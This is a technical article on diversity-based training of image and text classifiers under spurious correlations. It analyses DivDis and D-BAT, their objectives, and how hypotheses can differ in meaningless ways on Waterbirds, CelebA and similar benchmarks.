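# When diverse classifiers differ in ways that mean nothing

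## Diverse classifiers and the kinds of difference between them

A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labelled and then assigns labels to new inputs, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph. Ordinary training produces one classifier. Some methods instead train several on the same labels and penalize them for behaving alike, so that each might capture a different concept the labels could stand for. Each classifier is then a hypothesis about what the labels mean. These methods fail when the hypotheses differ in a way that involves no second concept.

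A common test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Its 4,795 training images show waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water and land, with most birds matched to their habitat. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) made the test harder by deleting the mismatched training images, so every remaining waterbird is on water and every remaining landbird is on land. A classifier that uses the bird now gets every training image right, and so does one that uses only the background. They disagree about a duck on a lawn, but the training set contains no such image.

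### Underspecification and simplicity bias

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has a whole family of solutions. Lee and colleagues write the family down as a set:

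$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every classifier the chosen kind of network can represent, $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the average error of classifier $f$ on the training distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Underspecification matters when members of this set predict differently on new inputs. On the altered Waterbirds data, the background classifier belongs to the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

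A misleading cue can also cause problems without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the image of the lesion lacks, and then the most accurate classifier on the training data has to use it. Diversity methods help little in that case, because they need at least two hypotheses that fit the labels well.

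The altered Waterbirds data are an extreme case, called a complete spurious correlation, in which two features always agree in training, so the labels don't determine which one is intended. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, define the "spurious ratio" as the proportion of inputs on which an unintended rule gives the same answer as the intended one. A ratio of 1 is a complete spurious correlation. At 0.5, with two classes, the unintended rule is no better than chance, and at 0 it is always wrong.

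Among the classifiers that fit, gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, tends to find one that uses the simplest predictive feature and ignores the others. Researchers call this simplicity bias. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on handwritten digits in which each of the ten digits had its own colour, then tested it on digits in random colours. Accuracy fell to 12.3%, where guessing gives 10%. In another of their datasets, each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Digit and vehicle predicted the label equally well in training, but only the vehicle predicted it at test time. The standard network scored 50.0%, which is chance.

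Retraining with a new random seed changes the network's starting weights, among other arbitrary details, but every run has the same bias. In 2022 Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on the altered Waterbirds data and scored them by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The pair reached 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither had learned to classify the bird rather than the background. In a toy problem with three equally usable input dimensions, their independently trained models all relied on roughly the same even mix of the three. Each run learns whatever the bias favours, which need not be a single feature.

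Changing the seed can still matter. D'Amour and colleagues found in 2020 that changing only the seed could alter behaviour on stress tests, which evaluate a model outside its training conditions, in vision, medical imaging, language and health-record tasks. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad discuss Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images labelled tumour or normal, where the test images come from hospitals absent from the training set. Networks trained from scratch with ten seeds varied greatly in accuracy at the new hospitals, but the variation almost disappeared when they froze one of those networks and retrained only its final classifier. A different seed can evidently change which features a network uses, but nothing directs that change towards a second concept, and where one cue is much the simplest, the features may not change at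 all. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) used several heads, small classifiers on top of a shared feature extractor, and found that their predictions converged when the heads had identical settings. Five heads with varied settings exposed the model's confusion better than fifteen identical ones.

### The two-stage recipe

Diversity methods write the difference into the training objective. In the common form that Benoit and colleagues give, $K$ hypotheses $h_1, \dots, h_K$ together minimise

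$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A(h_i, h_j)$$

The left-hand sum is the error of each hypothesis on the labelled data. The right-hand term is the diversity objective, where $A$ measures how similar two hypotheses are and the weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty for similarity. The hypotheses may be separate networks or heads on a shared feature extractor.

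After training, a user has to choose one of the heads. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabeled images by how strongly the heads disagree about them, ask a person to label the top few (16 in most of their experiments), and keep the head that is most accurate on them. A person can also look at a heat map of the image regions each head depends on. Many papers skip this step and report the accuracy of whichever hypothesis does best on labeled test data. This is called oracle selection, and it measures whether the set contained a good hypothesis, but not whether a user could have found it.

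Disagreement can also be useful as information. Pagliardini and colleagues combine their hypotheses so that the joint prediction is uncertain wherever the members conflict. Teney and colleagues propose counting how many mutually different models can be trained successfully on a dataset, as a sign of how underspecified the task is. In both cases, a user who sees two hypotheses disagree may conclude that the concept behind the labels is ambiguous.

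The methods differ in what $A$ compares. Some compare predictions on unlabeled target data, usually from a new distribution. Lee and colleagues' DivDis pushes these predictions towards statistical independence, while Pagliardini and colleagues' D-BAT pushes them towards outright disagreement. Both depend on unlabeled images in which bird and background do not always match. If the two always match there too, the bird classifier and the background classifier give identical predictions, and the objective does not favor the pair.

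Other methods compare input gradients, the derivatives of a classifier's output with respect to its input, which show how small changes to each pixel would alter the output. Teney and colleagues penalise pairs of models whose gradients align at the training images. This can separate two hypotheses even where they give the same answer. For example, on a picture of a duck on a lake, a bird classifier should respond to changes in the duck and a background classifier to changes in the lake.

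Comparing two classifiers' predictions or gradients does not directly measure whether they use different concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that if a copy of a classifier gives the opposite answer on every target image, the two disagree completely but rely on the same features. Teney and colleagues point out that two models can have orthogonal gradients and still give the same prediction on every natural image.

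### Meaningful and empty differences

A difference between hypotheses is semantically meaningful when it follows a distinction that people recognise and could want the label to track, such as bird against background. It is empty when it lowers the diversity objective without following any such distinction. A classifier can rely on a meaningful distinction and still be wrong for a particular task. The background classifier is useless to an ornithologist, but someone sorting photographs by habitat would want exactly that one, so a method that returns both the bird and background classifiers has succeeded. There is also no fixed list of meaningful features. Teney and colleagues observe that shape should usually outrank colour and texture in recognising birds, while the reverse can be sensible for traffic signs or medical images. No loss function can check whether a difference is meaningful,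 because the definition depends on what people recognise and want, so heat maps and accuracy on decorrelated test images are used as proxies.

Empty differences come in several kinds, and the simplest is sensitivity to changes that never occur in natural inputs. Two background classifiers might agree on every photograph anyone will take, even though one of them would change its answer if a single pixel in a blue sky turned bright green. Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and researchers usually assume that this part, called the data manifold, has far fewer dimensions than the whole space. A difference in how two classifiers treat inputs off the manifold can fully satisfy a gradient objective without ever affecting a prediction on a natural input.

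Arbitrary relabelling of the unlabeled points, by contrast, does change predictions on real images. A flexible network can fit the training labels and still label half of the unlabeled photographs "waterbird" in no pattern. Suppose there are two unlabeled images, both of landbirds, and three hypotheses that label them waterbird and landbird, landbird and waterbird, and waterbird twice. Any two hypotheses agree on at most one image, so the set counts as diverse, yet none gets more than one image right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabeled points and two classes, there are $2n-1$ hypotheses that fit the training data, agree pairwise on no more than half of the points, and all score no better than chance. For a thousand images, that is 1,999 classifiers. The proof shows only that such sets exist. How often training produces one depends on the network and its biases, so they conclude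 that diversity alone is not enough.

A third possibility is that a classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart. Suppose the unlabeled photographs come from a camera with slightly higher contrast than the one used for the training set. A classifier could follow the background in low-contrast images and reverse its answer in high-contrast ones. It would fit every training label and contradict the plain background classifier on every unlabeled image without learning anything about birds. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to promote diverse features when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning those features. This is an obvious concern in medical imaging, where a hospital's scanner or staining procedure can leave a visible trace in its images.

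Blends of two concepts are harder to categorize, because each concept in the blend is real. A blended hypothesis might add up how much the animal looks like a waterbird and how much the scene looks like water, and answer according to the total. In a two-dimensional example from Benoit and colleagues, the intended rule depends only on a point's horizontal coordinate and the unintended rule only on its vertical one. The first hypothesis uses the unintended rule, and the two rules always give opposite answers on the unlabeled points. An objective that rewards independence then favors a second hypothesis that agrees with the first on half of these points. The intended rule agrees on none of them, so it scores worse than a diagonal boundary, which uses both coordinates and agrees on exactly half. The diagonal solves the stated problem well, but it doesn't correspond to anything that anyone would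 want the label to mean.

The last kind of difference has a disputed place on the list. Some patterns that people do not perceive predict the label in new images as well as in the training set. For example, a faint, fine-grained regularity in plumage that no birdwatcher has ever noticed might reliably identify waterbirds. A hypothesis based on it would capture something true about waterbirds, unlike one that recognises cameras. By the definition above, the difference is still empty because it follows no distinction that people recognise. Teney and colleagues briefly take a more permissive view, describing each of their models as a different understanding of the task, "possibly incomprehensible to humans".

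### What an empty difference costs

Meaningless differences between classifiers can be mistaken for ambiguity. If two hypotheses disagree on a thousand tissue images because one of them has learned to recognise the hospital, a pathologist may be told that "tumour" has two readings when it has one. Her labels for the most disputed images then settle which hypothesis is the hospital detector, but teach her nothing about tumours. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* provides recent evidence against reading model disagreement as human ambiguity, though in a setting without this kind of diversity objective. Its model has a separate component that learns from records of human disagreement. Adding heads to the ensemble left the model's correlation with human disagreement at about 0.78, whereas removing the separate component made the correlation collapse.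 Models could be uncertain about cases that people find obvious and confident about cases that people contest.

The other problem is that the set of hypotheses can lack the intended one. If a method trains only two hypotheses, the second can differ from the first by an empty difference, which leaves no room for another concept. Benoit and colleagues stress that choosing among the hypotheses later cannot fix this, because the intended one is not in the set. Training more hypotheses did not help in their 2023 experiments. On the altered Waterbirds data, D-BAT with their second-best pretrained model had a best worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with either two or five hypotheses.

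Pushing harder for difference can even reduce what a set covers. In a pilot experiment in *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026), a system generated several hypotheses about a given fact and used each to search for the matching entry in a taxonomy. Prompting for diverse hypotheses made their search results overlap less, but together the hypotheses found fewer correct entries. The rate at which an individual hypothesis returned the correct entry in its first 200 results also fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. Retrieving text by prompting differs from training image classifiers, so the result is only a parallel, but in both cases hypotheses can become more different by becoming less plausible.

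## DivDis: statistically independent predictions

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, trains all its hypotheses in one network. A shared feature extractor, or backbone, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Each hypothesis is a head that computes its own weighted sums of those features and converts them into a probability for every class. Lee and colleagues first released the method in February 2022 and last revised their paper in February 2023.

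### The objective

Each training step uses one batch of labelled images and one batch of unlabeled target images. For $K$ heads $h_1, \dots, h_K$, the loss is

$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(h_i, h_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(h_i)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled images, which is small when a head gives the correct labels a high probability. It keeps every head accurate on the training data. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ depend only on the target images, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each counts.

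$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ is the mutual information between two heads, a measure of how much one head's answer on a target image reveals about the other's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(h_i, h_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\, p_j(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target images for which head $i$ predicts $a$ and head $j$ predicts $b$. The share for which head $i$ predicts $a$ is $p_i(a)$, and the share for which head $j$ predicts $b$ is $p_j(b)$. If the heads are statistically independent, $p(a,b)$ equals $p_i(a)\,p_j(b)$ for every $a$ and $b$, so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0.

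A head could achieve this by calling every target image a waterbird, because a constant answer reveals nothing about another head's answers. Lee and colleagues therefore add an optional penalty on each head's label marginal, the shares of target images that it assigns to the different classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(h_i) = \sum_{a} p_i(a) \log \frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}$$

The user chooses the expected shares $p(a)$. The label shares in the training data are a natural choice if the target data is expected to have similar shares. On the altered Waterbirds data, removing this penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5%.

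In a simple two-dimensional problem, both heads drew nearly the same boundary during roughly the first 100 training steps, as the cross-entropy fell and the mutual information rose. The mutual information then fell and the boundaries separated. Apparently, both heads first learn what simplicity bias favours, and then the diversity objective pushes them apart.

### What independence excludes

Lee and colleagues prefer independence to plain disagreement because a head and its exact opposite disagree on every input even though they use the same features. Mutual information scores an exact opposite as badly as an exact copy, since in both cases you can work out one head's answer from the other's.

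However, the score still depends only on how often each pair of answers from the two heads occurs. Suppose there are 100 target images, 25 in each combination of bird and background, and each label is expected on half of them. Head 1 follows the background, so it answers "waterbird" on the 50 water images and "landbird" on the 50 land images.

A second head that classifies by the bird predicts "waterbird" on 25 of the water images and 25 of the land images. Each of the four pairs of predictions then occurs on 25 images, so each has $p(a,b) = 0.25$. Each head makes each prediction half the time, so the product of the separate shares is also $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the mutual information is 0.

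Suppose that the target camera leaves a faint stripe of sensor noise on half of the water images and half of the land images, regardless of the bird, and that no training image has the stripe. A different second head could predict the label that matches the background on images without the stripe, and the opposite label on images with it. This head fits every training label. On the target images it predicts "waterbird" for 25 water images and 25 land images, as the bird head does, so its mutual information with head 1 is 0 and its label marginal is correct. But it classifies only about half of the birds correctly. No value of $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ can give the bird head a lower loss, because the target terms are identical for both heads.

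Heads can also satisfy the objective by being unsure. The code that Lee and colleagues provide does not count definite answers. It estimates the joint distribution from the predicted probabilities, averaged over the $B$ target images in a batch:

$$\hat{p}(a,b) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{x} h_i(a \mid x)\, h_j(b \mid x)$$

If head $j$ gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image, the factor $h_j(b \mid x)$ is always 0.5 and comes out of the sum, leaving $0.5\,\hat{p}_i(a)$. This is also the product of the two marginals, so the mutual information is 0 whatever head $i$ predicts. Head $j$'s average prediction is half waterbird and half landbird, so it satisfies the marginal penalty too. Two heads that both output 0.5 everywhere also have a mutual information of 0, even though their predictions are identical.

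Cross-entropy prevents this on the labelled images, so such a head has to be confident on the training data and unsure on the target data. A head that gives equal weight to bird and background would behave that way on mismatched images, because the two cues always agree in the altered Waterbirds training data but cancel out on an image such as a duck in a field. If every target image were a mismatch, this head would always output 0.5 and score 0. It does worse on the balanced set of 100 images because it still agrees with head 1 on the 50 matching ones.

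The table gives the scores for head 1 paired with each of these second heads, using natural logarithms. For uncertain heads, the middle columns contain sums of probabilities.

| Second head | "Waterbird" on 50 water images | "Waterbird" on 50 land images | Mutual information with head 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies head 1 | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always contradicts head 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Follows the bird | 25 | 25 | 0 |
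| Reverses on sensor noise | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Answers 0.5 everywhere | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Weighs bird and background equally | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0.13 |

All six heads satisfy the marginal penalty. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a method that encourages confident disagreement, which counts against the uncertain heads.

### How many labelings fit

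Sensor noise is only one way to divide the images. Benoit and colleagues point out that if a class of networks is expressive enough to represent any labeling, the training data restrict its predictions only on the training images. With $q$ classes, $n$ unlabeled images can still be labeled in $q^n$ ways, which is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for two classes and 100 images.

The objective rules out most of these labelings but still leaves far too many. In the example, a second head that gives definite answers has zero mutual information with head 1 and a balanced marginal only if it answers "waterbird" on exactly 25 water images and 25 land images. There are $\binom{50}{25}^2$ such labelings, about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$, or one in every 79. One of them labels every bird correctly and another labels every bird incorrectly. Nearly all the others match no feature that a person would recognise.

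Training more hypotheses does not guarantee a good one either. Benoit and colleagues prove that $2n-1$ hypotheses can pairwise differ on at least half of the $n$ unlabeled points and still do no better than chance (Proposition 2). The proof treats each hypothesis as a string of $n$ answers and uses the theory of error-correcting codes, which studies how to make strings of symbols differ in as many places as possible.

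Four images are enough to show how the construction works. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column is an image, with a plus for "waterbird" and a minus for "landbird". The four rows and their negations (every sign reversed) make eight labelings. Any two of them agree on two images, or on none if one is the negation of the other. Suppose the first two images show waterbirds and the last two show landbirds, so that the third row is correct. Of the other seven labelings, the negation of the third row gets every image wrong and the remaining six each get two right, so none is more than 50% accurate.

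Even if no row of the matrix matches the true labels, we can make any row match them by flipping all the signs in each column where that row is wrong. This doesn't change how diverse the set is, because flipping a column changes every hypothesis's answer on that image, so any two hypotheses that agreed there still agree.

The proposition does not hold for every $n$. The construction uses Hadamard matrices, and one with more than two rows can exist only when the number of rows is a multiple of four. With three images, for instance, no set of five hypotheses meets the conditions. Benoit and colleagues also extend the result to more classes, provided the number of classes $q$ is prime and $n$ is a power of $q$. With three classes and nine images, there are 26 hypotheses that each get at most a third of the images right and pairwise agree on at most a third.

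DivDis's objective is stricter than the condition in the proposition. It penalises a hypothesis paired with its own negation, and with balanced expected shares it also penalises the two constant labelings. But the second and fourth rows of $H$ avoid all of these penalties. Each labels two images "waterbird", they are independent of each other, and each is correct on two images. DivDis usually trains two heads, and heads that matched these rows would satisfy its target terms perfectly, though neither would be the bird classifier. When the true labels are evenly split, the same construction gives $n-2$ such hypotheses for any $n$ for which an $n \times n$ Hadamard matrix exists.

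### What training finds

Gradient descent may never return such a set, because networks learn some labelings much more easily than others, and labelings without a pattern are hard to learn. In 2023, Benoit and colleagues tested whether diversity training overrides this bias by measuring the agreement score of the hypotheses the training produced.

The score of a hypothesis is how often two networks make the same predictions on new images after both are trained, from different random starting weights, on one set of images labeled according to the hypothesis. If the labels follow a pattern that this kind of network can learn, both networks tend to extend it in the same way. They agree less when the labels are arbitrary, because they have no common pattern to extend.

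One test divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five, and used the group as the intended label. In the training set this label always matched another labeling that networks learn easily, while in the unlabeled set the two were uncorrelated. The intended labeling had an agreement score of 0.83, the DivDis hypotheses scored 0.81, and a comparison hypothesis that labeled the unlabeled images at random scored 0.63. On Waterbirds, with networks trained from scratch, the corresponding scores were 0.84, 0.91 and 0.55.

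These scores are good evidence against arbitrary relabelling. The heads followed patterns that other networks could learn, even though random labels would also have satisfied the diversity objective. But the patterns were mostly not the intended ones. Accuracy was 57.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 50%, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 28.9%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 81.3%, while the agreement score fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.86. The agreement score therefore does not show whether a hypothesis classifies birds well.

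Earlier work explains why. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov et al., 2022) searched for labelings with high agreement scores and found many that differed from human categories. Networks can even learn these labelings instead of the human one. When a discovered labeling matched the human labels throughout the training set, accuracy on the human labels was about 20% on test images where the two conflicted, compared with about 80% for an ordinary random split. A hypothesis that relied on a stripe of sensor noise could also have a high agreement score if every network could easily detect the stripe.

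### Blends of two features

A hypothesis can also follow a regular pattern that combines two concepts. Lee et al. and Benoit et al. both study a task in which each input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The points labelled class 1 fill the bottom-right quarter, and those labelled class 0 fill the top-left. Two rules fit these labelled points perfectly. The intended rule assigns class 1 when $x_1 > 0$, and the unintended rule assigns it when $x_2 < 0$.

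Benoit and colleagues fix the first hypothesis as the unintended rule and work out which straight boundary DivDis's objective selects for the second. When the unlabeled points lie only in the top-right and bottom-left quarters, the intended and unintended rules always give opposite answers. The intended rule therefore has the highest possible mutual information with the unintended one, which DivDis tries to minimize, and the diagonal rule $x_1 > x_2$ has the lowest.

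The unintended rule always outputs 0 in the top-right quarter and 1 in the bottom-left, while the diagonal rule outputs each label on half of the points in both quarters. The diagonal rule is therefore independent of the first hypothesis and assigns half of the unlabeled points to each class. It also fits the training data, because $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$ everywhere in the bottom-right quarter and smaller everywhere in the top-left. On points spread evenly over the whole square, it matches the intended rule 75% of the time, although it is neither of the two features.

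The argument for independence has a weakness. Two classifiers that disagree on every target image may be the same classifier with its answers reversed, but they may also use different concepts that happen to conflict on those images. If the target images showed only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, a correct bird classifier would disagree with a background classifier on every one, and DivDis would penalise the pair as heavily as two identical classifiers.

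How far the boundary tilts depends on the spurious ratio of the unlabeled data, the proportion of points on which the two rules agree. At a ratio of 0, the best boundary for the second hypothesis makes an angle of 45° with the horizontal axis. In the construction that Benoit and colleagues use, the angle is

$$\beta(r) = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right)$$

At $r = 0.25$ this is about 56°, still a blend, and at $r = 0.5$ it is 90°, a vertical boundary that matches the intended rule exactly. The proof covers a variant of DivDis that trains its hypotheses one after another. In the paper's experiments, ordinary DivDis, which trains both hypotheses together, likewise missed the intended rule at $r = 0$ and found both rules at $r = 0.5$.

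On pictures that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle, moving the spurious ratio away from the method's best value lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The effect was smaller on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the sequential variant of DivDis learned hair colour from training images in which it always matched gender. Its average accuracy was 86.1% at a ratio of 0.5 and 84.8% at 0. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the hypothesis at 0 was a blend, but if it was, it was only slightly less accurate.

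Even with balanced target data, DivDis can produce blends when it has more heads than there are features. Lee and colleagues spread their unlabeled points over all four quarters of the square. With two heads, DivDis found the vertical and horizontal boundaries. With 20, the boundaries fanned out over the whole range of lines that fit the training points, including the diagonal. Lee and colleagues present this as evidence that enough heads can cover the set of near-optimal classifiers. It does show coverage, but only two lines in that range depend on a single coordinate, and the rest are blends.

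Any boundary that fits the training data must pass through the centre of the square, and two such lines are independent only if they are perpendicular. No three of them can all be perpendicular to one another, so the objective can only spread the remaining heads between the two features, and it doesn't identify which heads are pure.

### Evidence about what the heads use

The two-dimensional experiments show most clearly what each head has learned, because the whole boundary is visible. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the intended coordinate in the labelled data, the intended rule no longer fitted perfectly and was harder to learn than its rival, but DivDis still recovered both boundaries. In the three-dimensional problem where independently trained models all relied on the same even mix of inputs, the predictions of different DivDis heads correlated with different inputs.

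The researchers had to use less direct methods for images. On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, DivDis reached more than 75% accuracy on the vehicle, while ordinary training stayed at chance. The researchers then made heat maps with Grad-CAM. On a training picture where both heads gave the same label, the map highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. The difference was equally clear in maps for six more pictures, so a person could choose the vehicle head without labelling any target images. But a heat map only shows which part of a picture influenced a head, not which feature of that part the head used, so the vehicle head may have used the shape of a truck or only its colours.

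A harder version of this test joins four small pictures (a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph), each of which predicts the label perfectly in training. The test data break the link between the pictures, which makes it possible to measure how well any head classifies each one. With four heads, the best scores were 99.4% for digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for photographs. Chance is 50%, and the reference upper bound for photographs is 68.7%. None of the four heads learned much about the photographs, so they did not learn all four concepts. The scores don't show whether the spare capacity went into a blend of cues or into a cue that another head already used.

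Most of the evidence on realistic data is worst-group accuracy on tasks where the spurious correlation holds for every training example but not for every unlabeled target example. The table compares DivDis, using one head chosen from two, with ordinary training. The portraits come from CelebA. The text task, from MultiNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

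| Intended label | Feature that always matched it in training | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Wearing lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| "Attractive" | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

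These figures are more informative than average accuracy would be. A classifier that used only the background would get every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. One that split each background by noise unrelated to the birds would score around 50%. At 82.4%, the chosen head must be using information about the bird. We can't tell from this figure which property of the bird it uses, or what the rejected head uses. The rejected head may follow the background, a blend of background and bird, or a meaningless pattern.

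The result also depends on the details of training. In their 2023 rerun on the altered Waterbirds data, Benoit and colleagues got 70.5% with a network pretrained in the same way. They switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training and used a different copy of the dataset.

The wavy-hair task is the exception. DivDis did worse there than ordinary training, and well below the 83.7% of Group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group of training examples with the highest loss. The unlabeled portraits included wavy hair without high cheekbones and the reverse, so they contained the data needed to separate the two features. Even so, neither DivDis head evidently learned the intended feature as well as a single classifier trained with Group DRO.

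DivDis also did poorly on the unaltered version of CelebA, in which hair colour usually but not always matches gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, against 81.1% for JTT, a method that trains a second time with extra weight on the images the first network got wrong. With both methods tuned on worst-group accuracy, DivDis reached 85.6% on unaltered Waterbirds and JTT reached 86.7%. With both tuned on average accuracy, which requires no background labels, DivDis reached 81.0% and JTT 62.5%.

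In their chest X-ray experiment, Lee and colleagues chose chest drains as the second feature. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and a classifier can learn to detect it instead of the condition. They trained two heads using unlabeled images, half of which showed a drain, and measured how often the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one. For patients without a drain, this rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with one, it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. They conclude that the chosen head relies more on the lung. The changes are in the right direction but small, and the head remained much better at detecting the condition when a drain was present.

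The largest experiment provides the least evidence about what the heads learned. DivDis trained on 455,954 labelled images of lymph-node tissue from the Camelyon17 dataset and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital absent from the labelled set. It reached 90.4% accuracy on the test images, compared with 86.7% for NoisyStudent, the best of the other methods tested that use unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that DivDis captures the implicit ambiguity in large unlabelled datasets. But they don't identify a second interpretation of "tumour", and average accuracy can't identify one either. The reported score would be the same if a rejected head had learned only to recognise the new hospital's staining.

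## D-BAT: disagreement and recognition of the dataset

Pagliardini and colleagues developed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in 2022, in parallel with DivDis. It trains separate networks one after another instead of several heads at once. The first network is trained normally on the labelled data. The second must fit the same labels but predict different labels from the first on unlabelled images from another distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks together, but training was unstable, and in a two-dimensional test neither network found the simplest boundary. They wanted to keep the simplest classifier because it may be the intended one.

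### The agreement loss

With two classes, the penalty for an unlabeled image $x$ is

$$A_x(h_1, h_2) = -\log\left( p_1(0)\, p_2(1) + p_1(1)\, p_2(0) \right)$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $y$. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that two labels would differ if we drew one at random from each network's prediction. The second network minimises its cross-entropy on the labelled images plus $\alpha$ times this penalty on the unlabeled ones.

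Suppose the first network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99. If the second gives "landbird" 0.99, the sum is about 0.98 and the penalty is 0.02. If the second also gives "waterbird" 0.99, the penalty is 3.92. If the second gives each class 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the first predicts, so being unsure doesn't minimize this loss, though it can minimize DivDis's. The penalty also applies to each image separately, whereas estimating mutual information takes many images. For tasks with more than two classes, D-BAT treats the new network's predicted class as one class and groups the rest into the other.

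A copy of the first network with every answer reversed would have the lowest possible penalty. The labeled data rule out that copy because it would get every training label wrong, but they don't rule out a network that reverses the first network's answers only on the unlabeled images.

### The worst-case argument

Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from discrepancy theory, which studies how far two classifiers can differ on new data. They assume that some classifier $h^\star$ is right on both the training data and the new data. The error of the first network $h_1$ on the new data is then its disagreement with $h^\star$. Nobody knows $h^\star$, but it belongs to $\mathcal{H}_t^\star$, the set of classifiers that fit the training data best. Therefore

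$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1, h^\star) \le \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_t^\star} \mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1, h_2)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}$ measures disagreement on the new data. A second network that fits the labels and otherwise disagrees as much as it can approximates the right-hand side. It shows how wrong the first network might be. If the second network also joins the set of hypotheses, the set covers more of $\mathcal{H}_t^\star$, and one member is more likely to be close to $h^\star$.

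The inequality is sound, but the classifier that reaches the maximum need not resemble $h^\star$. If the networks can represent any labelling, then $\mathcal{H}_t^\star$ contains a classifier that disagrees with $h_1$ on every unlabeled image, provided none of those images is in the training set. The bound then implies only that the first network could be wrong on every one of them.

### Two features and nothing else

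Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives conditions under which disagreement does produce a second concept. Each input has a colour $c$ and a shape $s$, each either 0 or 1. Half of the training inputs have $c = s = 0$ and label 0, and the other half have $c = s = 1$ and label 1. The first network has learned to output $c$. According to the theorem, the second network will output $s$ regardless of colour.

The proof uses unlabeled inputs in which colour and shape conflict, half of them $(c,s) = (1,0)$ and half $(0,1)$. (The theorem's wording is looser, and would also allow some unlabeled inputs on which the two match.) The first network is certain of its answers, so the average penalty reduces to

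$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[ -\log P_2(Y{=}0 \mid 1,0) - \log P_2(Y{=}1 \mid 0,1) \right]$$

where $P_2$ is the second network's prediction. This is zero only if the second network answers 0 for $(1,0)$ and 1 for $(0,1)$. The labels already require 0 for $(0,0)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$. All four answers now equal the shape.

The theorem's setting has only four possible inputs. The labels determine the outputs for two of them and the disagreement determines the outputs for the other two, so exactly one function remains, which is shape. The theorem therefore shows that D-BAT finds shape when no other function is possible.

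The paper's two-dimensional demonstration has the same limitation. A vertical line separates the two classes, and so does a more complicated boundary based on the other coordinate. The first network learned the line and the second learned the complicated boundary. For this demonstration, Pagliardini and colleagues had no separate unlabeled dataset. They used adversarial perturbations, small changes to the training points chosen to make the two networks disagree as much as possible:

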